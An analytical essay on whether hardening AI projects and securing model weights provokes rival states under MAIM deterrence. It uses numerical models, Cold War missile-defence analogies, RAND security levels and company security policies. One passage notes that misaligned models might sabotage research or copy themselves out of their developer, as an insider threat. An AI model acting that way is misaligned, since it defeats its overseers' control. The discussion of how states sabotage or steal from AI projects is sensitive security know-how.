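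If China fears disempowerment, sabotage has a 36% chance of holding the United States back, by Delaney's numbers (0.6 × 0.6). The overall chance is lower, about one in four, because it also counts futures in which China isn't afraid and so wouldn't start a war. The overall figure therefore understates what weight security could take away from a frightened China. A government that thought it had a one-in-three chance of stopping a mortal threat would care a great deal about losing that chance. The critics show that the protection is unreliable, but a frightened rival might still depend on it.

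### Hardening as evidence of bad intentions

Missile defense also alarms a rival because of what it seems to reveal about the builder's plans. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that if a state hardens its AI project against sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider what to do next.

Their scenario covers only a state that has already ignored demands for transparency, refused to negotiate and kept going through several rounds of sabotage. By then its rivals would have plenty of evidence even without the hardening.

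Some made-up numbers show how little the hardening might add. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is making a bid for dominance. A's hackers damage B's project, and B tightens its network security. Almost any victim would do that, so say that B would do it with 99% probability if it were bidding for dominance and 90% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate should become:

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32

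A's estimate of the chance that B is bidding for dominance has barely moved. Now suppose B also refuses inspections, which it would do with 90% probability if it were bidding for dominance but only 40% if it had nothing to hide. A's estimate rises to about 51%, so the refusal is much stronger evidence than the hardening.

Weight security should reveal even less if a company adopts it before anyone has attacked, because the company also has criminals and competitors to worry about. A bunker under a mountain is harder to explain that way, since those groups don't attack with missiles. This gives weight security an advantage over the fortifications in the ABM passage, but the advantage shrinks as the measures become more extreme. Criminals and competitors can't fully explain heavy spending on measures needed only against the most capable intelligence agencies.

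Hendrycks and Khoja also count expensive hardening as a benefit, because it slows the leader down. This is in some tension with treating hardening as a sign of aggression. A state that follows their reasoning would sabotage its rival partly to make the rival spend money on defenses, then treat those defenses as proof that the rival was dangerous.

### What changes if MAIM rests on preemption

Some critics of MAIM object that it lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation nearly certain, while an AI project has no equally clear moment of attack and sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong standard because nuclear deterrence involves retaliating after an attack, while MAIM aims to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear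 program. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and say the argument for MAIM rests on the features of AI itself.

This answers the critics fairly well, but it weakens the comparison with ABM systems. In the warhead example, B's 80% shield was dangerous because B's first strike would leave A only a few warheads to fire at it. MAIM has no such first strike. B's network security leaves A's hackers, informants and missiles intact, so A can use all of them and keep trying.

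As an illustration, suppose A has time for ten independent attempts to sabotage B's project, and one success is enough:

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50%, before B improves its security | 99.9% |
| 10%, after a large improvement | 65% |
| 1%, after an extreme improvement | 10% |

Going from 50% to 10% is an 80% reduction, the same as the shield's, but A still has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding. Only extreme security removes most of A's threat. This suggests that moderate security improvements are less alarming than moderate missile defenses, and that the comparison becomes more accurate near SL5. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because B learns from each failure, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that the stock of usable methods eventually runs out.

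Preemption has its own danger, however. If a state starts moving an unfinished nuclear weapons plant into a mountain, a rival that was content to wait might attack now, because it won't be able to later. This can happen even if the plant doesn't make anyone's retaliation less effective. If MAIM is about preemption, hardening a data center against attack is more like burying the plant than building an ABM system, and it could be just as provocative.

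Securing weights against theft fits this new comparison less well. A rival wouldn't bomb the plant just because the state had locked the blueprints in a safe, unless copying them had been the rival's only way to keep up. But if the state also secured the plant's computers against attacks like Stuxnet, the rival would lose a way to stop the work. Many of the same measures may protect against both copying and tampering, and a rival might not be able to tell which kind of security it was facing.

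### When hacking no longer works

Blocking cyberattacks might leave a rival with only more violent options. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect major AI projects to become much more secure as the stakes rise. A leading developer could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A government might then risk nuclear war by striking a data center where it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system.

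According to the paper, this could happen before security is perfect, if some states lost the ability to sabotage or could no longer do enough damage to matter. The paper also cites evidence that severe, well-aimed cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between states that are good at them. If so, the gentler rungs of the escalation ladder may already be weaker than MAIM's supporters hope, and better security would remove less capacity for sabotage than it seems to.

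They present all this as a weakness of MAIM, not as a reason to keep AI projects insecure. Delaney's advice about SL5 turns a similar concern into a policy of leaving projects open to hackers so that nobody has to use missiles.

One reply is that a rival that couldn't hack its way in wouldn't have to go straight to open attack, because many kinds of sabotage fall between hacking and a missile strike. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, damage a data center's grid connection or blow up the building. Weight security would do little to prevent the first two.

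It might also decide that attacking wasn't worth it. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear in flight, so even a conventional strike could look like the start of a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a government that takes this seriously may be reluctant to take even the less escalatory steps.

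The commenter who put the odds of MAIM near 60% expects a different response. In one of the two ways they imagine the regime collapsing, defenses against cyberattack become too effective, and China, not wanting to escalate, puts its effort into its own AI project instead. Automated programmers could strengthen these defenses by checking all of a developer's software and by replacing human employees, who are often the easiest people for a foreign agency to recruit.

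It isn't obvious whether a rival would race or bomb, but a government facing an enormous risk of retaliation seems more likely to race, at least while it thinks it has some chance of catching up. Racing is still provocative, and it's dangerous if it leads people to neglect safety. But the danger is much less immediate than the missile strike in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, and the leading side would have time to respond with negotiations or shared limits.

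### The case that resilience keeps the peace

Several researchers at RAND draw almost the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked. Peace held because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a permanent policy.

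Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress. Both would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. And both would make their societies, including their AI industries, able to withstand attacks. For AI projects, this means concealing and dispersing facilities, hardening them against virtual and physical attack, and having spares. These are among the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid.

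In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubted that sabotage was a credible threat. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. A policy of preventive attack would also make both sides nearly paranoid about each other. By this reasoning, making a project harder to attack helps because it reduces the temptation to attack.

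*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing anyone down. A country that could counter whatever weapons its rival's AI produced would have less need to steal or sabotage that AI.

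Game theory offers some support for resilience. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If security made sabotage impossible for both countries and changed nothing else, they would get the better, cooperative outcome. In the paper's later models, which add new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, it is less clear that removing sabotage would help.

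Mazarr and MAIM's defenders disagree mostly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually, through many small advances, and to be much better in some fields than others. No single breakthrough would then give one country total superiority, and a rival that couldn't sabotage a project would have time to adjust. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI research by AI systems could turn a short lead into dominance. If they're right, resilience protects the leader's AI industry during the months when everyone else most needs to slow it down. Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter too, because states that expected a sudden transition might be tempted to attack whether or not one was coming.

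Mazarr's plan is also difficult in practice because it asks each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI projects while allowing each to conceal its own. Neither side can learn everything about projects that the other is able to hide. Security that prevents damage but allows inspection would fit the plan better than secrecy.

### Cities and silos

Both sides of this debate find support in the Cold War because the effect of a missile shield depends on what it protects. Jervis treated defending cities as mainly offensive and defending missile silos as purely defensive.

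The warhead example shows how defending missile silos differs from defending cities. A has 100 warheads, and only 10 would survive a surprise attack by B. If A puts interceptors around its silos, 50 would survive. If B has no shield of its own, a first strike would then bring 50 warheads down on B instead of 10, so B has more reason not to attack. B loses nothing it needs for its own safety, because its missiles can still reach A's cities. If A put the same interceptors around its cities, fewer of B's missiles would get through, and A could threaten B with less fear of retaliation.

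The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes mutual deterrence as depending on weapons that can survive a first strike. Missile defenses around silos protect those weapons, while defenses around cities intercept them when they are launched in retaliation.

At first sight, weight security resembles a silo defense more than a city defense, because it leaves the rival's nuclear forces as strong as before.

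But silos protect missiles from destruction, while a thief who copies model weights leaves the original intact. The AI equivalent of a hardened silo is enough backup copies and spare data centers to keep operating after an attack. This resilience can make weights harder to secure, because each additional copy must be guarded and each additional site gives thieves another place to try. RAND's arguments for resilience therefore support protecting projects from damage more than keeping weights secret. They apply best to defenses against tampering, which keep the owner's model working after an attack.

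Another difference, which matters more over time, is that a secure AI project keeps improving, while a missile in a stronger silo is no more powerful than it was before. (The missile might still be useful for a first strike, so even silo defenses were reassuring only up to a point.) The project's models might eventually help disarm a rival. If they did, security that had seemed like a silo defense in the early years would also have helped weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, as a city defense does.

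The comparison with city defenses therefore holds only if the project could become powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed rival, since otherwise there is no dominance for its security to protect. Today's commercial models don't meet this condition. The security must also block sabotage as well as theft, because otherwise the rival can still stop the project. Measures that only prevent copying don't do this. SL5 around a project openly trying to automate AI research might come close to meeting both conditions.

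A leader in AI could try to keep its security closer to hardened missile silos than to missile defense by limiting what the protected AI may do. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules requiring its models never to help it overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to build a successor without the same restriction, but doubts that it would accept such tight limits on itself. China would also need a way to check that the models followed these rules. The security would prevent it from stealing a copy to examine, so it would probably want its own inspectors to test the models.

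## A numerical model of when hardening invites attack

Suppose again that B leads in AI and A is its rival. Whether A attacks B's project or waits depends on how afraid A is, whether A could catch up by stealing B's model weights, and how well an attack would work. A small model illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, so it can show whether each kind of hardening makes A more or less likely to attack, but not how likely a war is.

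- L = 100 is what A loses if B gains a decisive strategic advantage and A has no answer to it.
- d = 20% is the chance that B gains such an advantage if nobody stops it.
- t = 50% is the chance that A could close the gap by stealing B's weights.
- s = 60% is the chance that an attack by A stops the project.
- C = 8 is what an attack costs A, including anything B does in return.

If A waits, its expected loss is d × (1 − t) × L, or 10. An attack removes a share s of that loss, so A attacks when

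s × d × (1 − t) × L > C

With these numbers the left side is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 6. That is less than 8, so A waits. The table shows what happens when B blocks theft (t falls to 10%), sabotage (s falls to 30%) or both.

| What B has blocked | A's expected loss if it waits | A's gain from attacking | Does an attack costing 8 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | No |
| Theft | 18 | 10.8 | Yes |
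| Sabotage | 10 | 3 | No |
| Theft and sabotage | 18 | 5.4 | No |
| Theft, but with d at 2% | 1.8 | about 1 | No |

If security blocks only theft, A attacks when it would otherwise have waited, because it has lost theft as insurance but can still wreck B's project. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that such security would force B to gather its project in one place. If that raised the chance of a successful attack to 80%, A's gain from attacking would rise further, to 14.4.

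Blocking sabotage as well reduces the gain to 5.4, so A goes back to waiting. But A is no safer, because its expected loss is still 18 and it now has less chance of reducing that loss.

Weight security changes A's decision only if d is between about 15% and 27%. Below that range A wouldn't attack, and above it A would, whether or not it could steal the weights. The effect also depends on how useful theft was. If A had so few chips that theft had only a 10% chance of closing the gap, blocking theft completely would raise the gain from attacking by just a ninth.

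A cost of 8 might be about right for covert sabotage, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country would surely cost more. At a cost of 20, A wouldn't gain by attacking even if the strike were certain to work and theft were impossible. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a government might attack anyway because it thought it could keep a limited attack, and the war that followed, from growing into a full nuclear exchange. In the model, that government would be using a low value for C, perhaps wrongly.

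### Before the hardening is finished

So far A has looked only at B's present security. Now suppose B starts a two-year program to block both theft and sabotage, and A finds out. Theft works today, but it won't by the time B is close to an advantage, so A should already expect to lose 18 if it waits. Sabotage still has a 60% chance of success, but that will soon fall to 30%.

If A attacks now, it pays 8 and runs a 40% risk that the attack fails and leaves it facing the loss of 18 anyway:

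8 + 0.4 × 18 = 15.2

Attacking early reduces A's expected loss by 10.8 but causes A a loss of 8, which leaves A 2.8 better off than if it waits. An attack no longer benefits A once the program is finished, so the danger lies between A's discovery of the plan and the program's completion.

B could avoid this by blocking sabotage first, but only if A doesn't anticipate the second step. A's gain from attacking would then be 3 after the first step and 5.4 after the second, both well below 8. If A does anticipate the second step, it will compare 15.2 with 18 on the first day, whichever order B chooses. B can still shorten the interval by protecting against sabotage faster, since an attack is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success falls below about 44%.

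The interval is probably longer for bunkers than for weight security. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying data centers could raise a project's total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Construction on that scale would take years and would be visible from satellites. A company can tighten access to its weights faster and less visibly, although a spy already in its network might notice.

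### Which case resembles missile defense

Blocking both theft and sabotage is like building an ABM system when d is 20%, because it leaves A more exposed and less able to protect itself. It also tempts A to act before the work is finished, as the shield did in the warhead example.

Blocking only theft is less like an ABM system, because it leaves A's saboteurs as effective as before. But it is the only finished state in the table in which A attacks, so a measure can provoke an attack without working the way missile defense does.

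With d at 2%, the comparison fails altogether. Blocking theft raises A's expected loss from 1 to 1.8, but no change in B's security gives A a reason to attack. In this model, whether A attacks depends much more on how much it fears B's project than on how well B secures it.

### Why A and B might not make a deal

In the illustration, A and B never negotiate, though both should want to. A gains only 2.8 by attacking early, and B would presumably give up more than that to avoid an attack. B could offer A something worth 3, perhaps access to chips, and hand it over gradually while the security work goes on, so that A would lose the rest by attacking.

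In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why such deals can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. Two states divide a stream of benefits, and either can fight for the whole of it. Fighting destroys part of the stream, so some division is always better for both than war. But if one state is growing stronger, it can't bind itself to honor the division later. The declining state knows this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

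War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two would save by not fighting. In Powell's simplest case, with states that care a great deal about the future, the condition is

Δ × (1 − w) > w

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and w is the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, preventive war makes sense only when the rising state's chance of winning would increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no increase is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. A preventive war against a nuclear power therefore makes sense in this model only if the attacker expects the war to stay limited.

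Powell's model doesn't include theft, but theft would make Δ smaller. Suppose B's chance of winning a war would rise by 40 percentage points if its weights were secure and by 20 if A could copy them. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, A would fight in the first case and settle in the second. This is the same effect as in the illustration, and it occurs even though the two sides can bargain.

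Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. Rational states may fight because they hide their strength and resolve from each other, or because they can't commit to an agreement. Delaney thinks both contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the inability to commit contributes more.

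Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation of preventive war doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The illustration has a similar gap because it treats a successful attack as final, when B might well rebuild. If a successful attack prevents only half of A's loss, A's gain from attacking after B blocks theft falls from 10.8 to 5.4, and A has no reason to attack.

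### Promises that would lower the fear

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the published model closest to the illustration. In this model, a leader knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to threaten its rival's survival, but the rival doesn't. The leader can signal restraint, and the rival then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. If the rival doesn't, the leader is certain to get the advantage.

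In one version, a leader that is restrained today may turn aggressive before it gets the advantage, for instance because a new government takes over. The rival then holds back only if

chance that the leader turns aggressive ≤ cost of conflict ÷ loss from domination

With a cost of 8 and a loss of 100, the rival attacks once that chance exceeds 8%. The illustration gives the same answer if attacks always succeed and theft is impossible. Allowing for failed attacks and for theft raises the threshold to 27%, and securing the weights lowers it again to 15%. (The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since d also covers the possibility that B never gets a decisive advantage at all.)

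A leader could offset the effect of its weight security by making its rival less afraid. If B blocks theft but also persuades A that d is 10% instead of 20%, A's gain from attacking is 5.4. But Patell and Guest find that, in their model, spending money just to show goodwill doesn't reassure a rival, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain by avoiding an attack and would spend it too. A promise can work if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance, which is a lot to put at stake. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the leader would abuse it, since modest reassurance might be enough.

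### How security could embolden the leader

In the illustration, B hardens its project and otherwise behaves as before. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, shows why this assumption matters. The article treats a nuclear crisis as brinkmanship, in which two states take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control until one backs down or disaster strikes. A state's resolve is the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail. If both states know which has more resolve, the less resolute one never escalates, so crises happen when they are unsure.

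Suppose an American president would accept a 10% risk of one missile hitting a city. With a shield that stops half of all missiles, the president could press on until the risk of a launch reached 20%. The adversary, facing a more determined opponent, is somewhat more likely to back down. But Powell concludes that, unless the shield is extremely effective, it probably raises both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk of a weapon getting through. This holds even if the president doesn't overestimate the shield, because pressing harder is a sensible response to being better protected.

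The same could happen with AI. If B's leaders felt safe behind their new security and pushed the project harder, d might rise from 20% to 30%. A's gain from attacking the fully hardened project would then be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 8.1

That is just enough to make an attack worthwhile. Blocking both theft and sabotage kept the peace earlier only because B didn't take advantage of its safety. The protected side behaves as it does in Powell's case, but Powell's adversary could already strike American cities, whereas A is trying to stop something that doesn't exist yet.

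### Races in which nobody attacks

Most formal models of AI races leave out attacks and focus on whether states will sacrifice safety for speed, which is another form of provocation. The next two models also leave out theft, but both include the loser's share of the winnings, which theft would increase.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to build AGI, and if either accelerates, the added danger harms both. Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 10. Suppose also that a country accelerating alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Its expected prize then rises by 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than the loss of 10, so both countries accelerate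 although both would be better off if neither did.

If theft made second place worth 60, a country would gain only 0.2 × 40 = 8 by accelerating. Two countries that trusted each other could then both keep to the normal pace. Securing the weights would take them back to the first situation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable and fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes everything, the paper's formula implies that each would join the other in a pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, the threshold drops to 0.8. Theft that gave the loser such a share would therefore make a pause easier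 to sustain.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that companies racing to AGI may rush ahead even when they expect to lose money by doing so. A catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company caused it, so that harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following. Checking on one another's research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

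Weight security could also affect a race by limiting what rivals know about each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues build on a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competing teams decide how much care to take. In that model, knowing too much about a rival's progress leads teams to skimp on safety, which makes disaster more likely. Security that hid B's progress might therefore make both sides more careful, but MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

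The 2016 result concerns safety precautions, though, and a rival that can attack may make a worse decision with less information. If the true value of d is 2% but A can't see into the project and guesses 20%, it will think that an attack gains 10.8 when it gains about 1. Better information would not always make A less likely to attack, either. Powell's article on commitment points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

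The illustration leaves out an interest that A and B share, since A also gains when B keeps its weights away from terrorists. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, whose games include sabotage, later adds the risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, which could give the United States and China reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

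## Security standards: which attackers and which attacks the measures stop

In the numerical model, B could choose separately whether to block theft and whether to block sabotage. A real company uses guards, background checks, access rules and specially designed chips, and many of these protect against several threats. Published security standards help show which measures address which threats. They also help test the claim that a company would want strong weight security even if no government were hostile.

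### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, in five "operational capacity" categories:

| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
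| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Each Security Level matches one category, so a system at SL3 should stop attackers in OC3 and every category below it. OC3 includes insiders, even though a disgruntled employee has far less than $1 million to spend. Insiders already have access, and RAND judges that stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate.

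RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone reach a model's weights. It rates eight of them as probably beyond all attackers up to OC3 but within reach of states. A company that no government wanted to attack would therefore still face about 30. This is decent evidence that weight security has a commercial purpose, although the ratings come from interviews with experts, who agreed much more about criminals than about states.

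The measures up to SL3 also look like commercial security, and most would be familiar to people who work at a bank. A company encrypts its weights, keeps every copy on a few monitored systems, reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, runs a program to detect rogue employees and pays outsiders to test its defenses.

SL4's measures are harder to explain by crime alone. At this level, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors, and four independent layers of security instead of SL3's two. SL5 has eight layers, a completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone. Few businesses would choose SL5 just to keep out thieves, because it puts security so far ahead of keeping the system running that engineers couldn't connect an outside device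 to fix a critical fault.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a company would lose $500 million if criminals stole its weights, and the yearly chance of this is 10% at SL2, 1% at SL3 and 0.5% at SL5. Moving from SL2 to SL3 saves an expected $45 million a year. Going on to SL5 saves another $2.5 million, which wouldn't begin to pay for a new kind of data center. Theft by a foreign government hardly changes the sum, since it does little damage to sales. *AI Security Priorities* accordingly calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. (Some of its authors work for a firm that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

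AI models could give companies another reason to go further. IFP expects them to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If ten criminals with good AI can do what used to take a hundred intelligence officers, SL4 would be a sensible precaution even against criminals.

The other risk comes from a company's own AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, as a kind of insider threat, and say the defenses against them overlap substantially with those against states. A rival that fears a loss of control should welcome such defenses. However, a company needs to contain a model only if it is capable enough to be dangerous, and a rival would most fear the company having that kind of model.

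### What each measure hinders

RAND's levels concern only the theft of weights, so any protection they give against sabotage is a side effect. The table shows what the main measures would probably do, judging by how they work. "Spying" here means learning about the project without taking the weights.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Spying | Cyber sabotage | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
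| Access limits | Hinders | Partly | Hinders | No effect |
| Cap on outgoing data | Hinders strongly | Slightly | No effect | No effect |
| Confidential computing | Hinders | Partly | Partly | No effect |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Only by insiders |
| Supply-chain checks | Hinders | Partly | Hinders | No effect |
| Network isolation | Hinders strongly | Hinders | Hinders strongly | No effect |
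| Site protection | Hinders | Hinders | Partly | Stops intruders, not missiles |

The cap on outgoing data is the measure most specific to theft. It works because frontier models are enormous, taking up terabytes of storage. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 10 kilobytes a second:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds

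That is more than six years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. The same connection could still carry more than a thousand words every second. Thiergart and colleagues like this measure because it limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft in progress.

A cap on outbound data doesn't restrict what enters a system, so it does little to stop sabotage. It is also of little use against spying. A model's architecture is far smaller than its weights, and RAND points out that an engineer could memorize it. The know-how behind a model is even harder to protect because, as RAND explains in its work on algorithmic insights, it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

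The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that puts little burden on legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm those users. The SL5 draft also acknowledges that a company would need something else if its model weren't much larger than the output it has to send out.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware, so someone who takes over the surrounding computer still can't read the weights. It mainly protects against theft. Combined with a rule that chips run only approved code, it also makes tampering harder, but it can't keep a data center running after someone cuts the power. Thiergart and colleagues say today's commercial AI chips don't meet SL5's requirements, partly because their makers don't try to protect them against physical attack.

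Network isolation, vetting and supply-chain checks all hinder theft, spying and sabotage. A foreign hacker will struggle to get into a network that has no outside connection, whatever the purpose. Vetting is meant to catch an employee whom a foreign agency has recruited, whether that employee would copy the weights, report on progress or damage the model. Supply-chain checks protect against equipment that has been tampered with for any of these purposes.

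Even if a company adopts isolation and vetting purely to protect its weights, it might still deprive a rival of its means of covert sabotage, which is the outcome MAIM's supporters worry about.

The site rules in the SL5 draft cover fences, guarded entrances, windowless rooms and shielding against leaking signals, none of which would stop a missile. Other parts of the draft might make a missile attack easier. Systems with direct access to the weights must sit in a "Weight Enclave", and each enclave must be in a single facility. Staff must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which the draft says may make it infeasible to spread training over several sites.

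A company could keep enclaves in several places so that one strike wouldn't destroy every copy of a model, but that strike could well halt a training run. This somewhat supports the prediction in *The Manhattan Trap* that protecting weights from states would concentrate an AI project. It also fits Delaney's advice that people who favor MAIM should forgo SL5.

Caps and confidential computing come closest to protecting a company's weights while leaving the rest open. So would a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights, which *AI Security Priorities* ranks eighth among the most important areas for work. Some of the SL5 draft's building rules depend on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research. But the draft as a whole is meant to keep models secret, unaltered and available, and it covers states that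 want to stop a rival's project as well as states that want to copy it.

Security that blocks theft but not sabotage would suit MAIM well. But it isn't obviously the safest choice, because blocking theft alone led A to attack in the numerical model. Companies are also unlikely to advertise that saboteurs can get in.

### Closed to terrorists, open to superpowers

In commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks recommends putting security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers. He grants that SL5 has benefits but calls it a daunting task and arguably much less crucial than stopping non-state groups and insiders. For those attackers, he names SL3 or SL4.

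One reason is that powerful states can deter each other, while nobody can reliably deter terrorists. Another is that keeping secrets from a determined superpower would take time and money that American companies need to compete. It would also make staffing harder, because many researchers at American AI companies come from rival countries or have family there, and many others wouldn't get a security clearance.

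These objections to SL5 are practical and don't depend on MAIM. MAIM adds another reason to stop short of SL5, because it requires projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

It matters a good deal whether the line falls at SL3, where *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would put it, or at SL4. Hendrycks's willingness to go to SL4 can be explained, though it looks like a mistake at first. RAND estimates that the top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A government that saw an AI project as a threat to its survival would presumably make sabotaging it an OC5 operation, which SL4 isn't built to stop.

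Watching a dozen ordinary-looking AI projects for years is more like routine work, and SL4 would hinder it. A rival might then still be able to sabotage a dangerous project but have little idea when to do so. MAIM's critics already think monitoring is one of its weakest points, so SL3 seems to fit the theory better.

An OC5 operation has a thousand times the budget of an OC3 one, so in theory there is a wide gap between the attackers to be kept out and those to be let in. But the gap may shrink as AI makes criminals more capable, and a company that strengthens its security to keep them out will also stop a growing number of ordinary state operations.

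The experts also disagreed about where the upper levels lie. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, in which case ordinary commercial security could already undermine MAIM. Others said that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, even SL5 would do little to stop a superpower. A company can hardly aim for security that stops OC3 attackers but not OC5 ones when experts disagree this much about what would stop either.

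### What companies have committed to

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). The ASL-3 security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target the company specifically. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for states. These limits are close to those Hendrycks recommends.

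The planned ASL-3 controls Anthropic described in 2024 fit this range of attackers. They include temporary weight access that requires several people's approval, monitoring of everyone who uses that access, and decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic also planned mandatory code review and checks on outside software, which would hinder some saboteurs as well as thieves.

The company's later policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. SL4 appears in it only as a recommendation for the whole industry, for two kinds of model: those that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company thinks it might otherwise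 fall behind less careful competitors, which it believes would be bad for safety. (GovAI is a research organization that studies AI governance.)

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched the first of these by April 2026. Its summaries of revisions later that month and in May mention no change to these plans.

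In its policy, Anthropic would set the industry's security by the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and says that those inside it needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime ever included Chinese developers, a rival state could reduce the security aimed at it by joining.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now applies "Security Level 2+" to the risk of misuse, meaning RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, an earlier revision assigned the framework's highest protection, Security Level 4, to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

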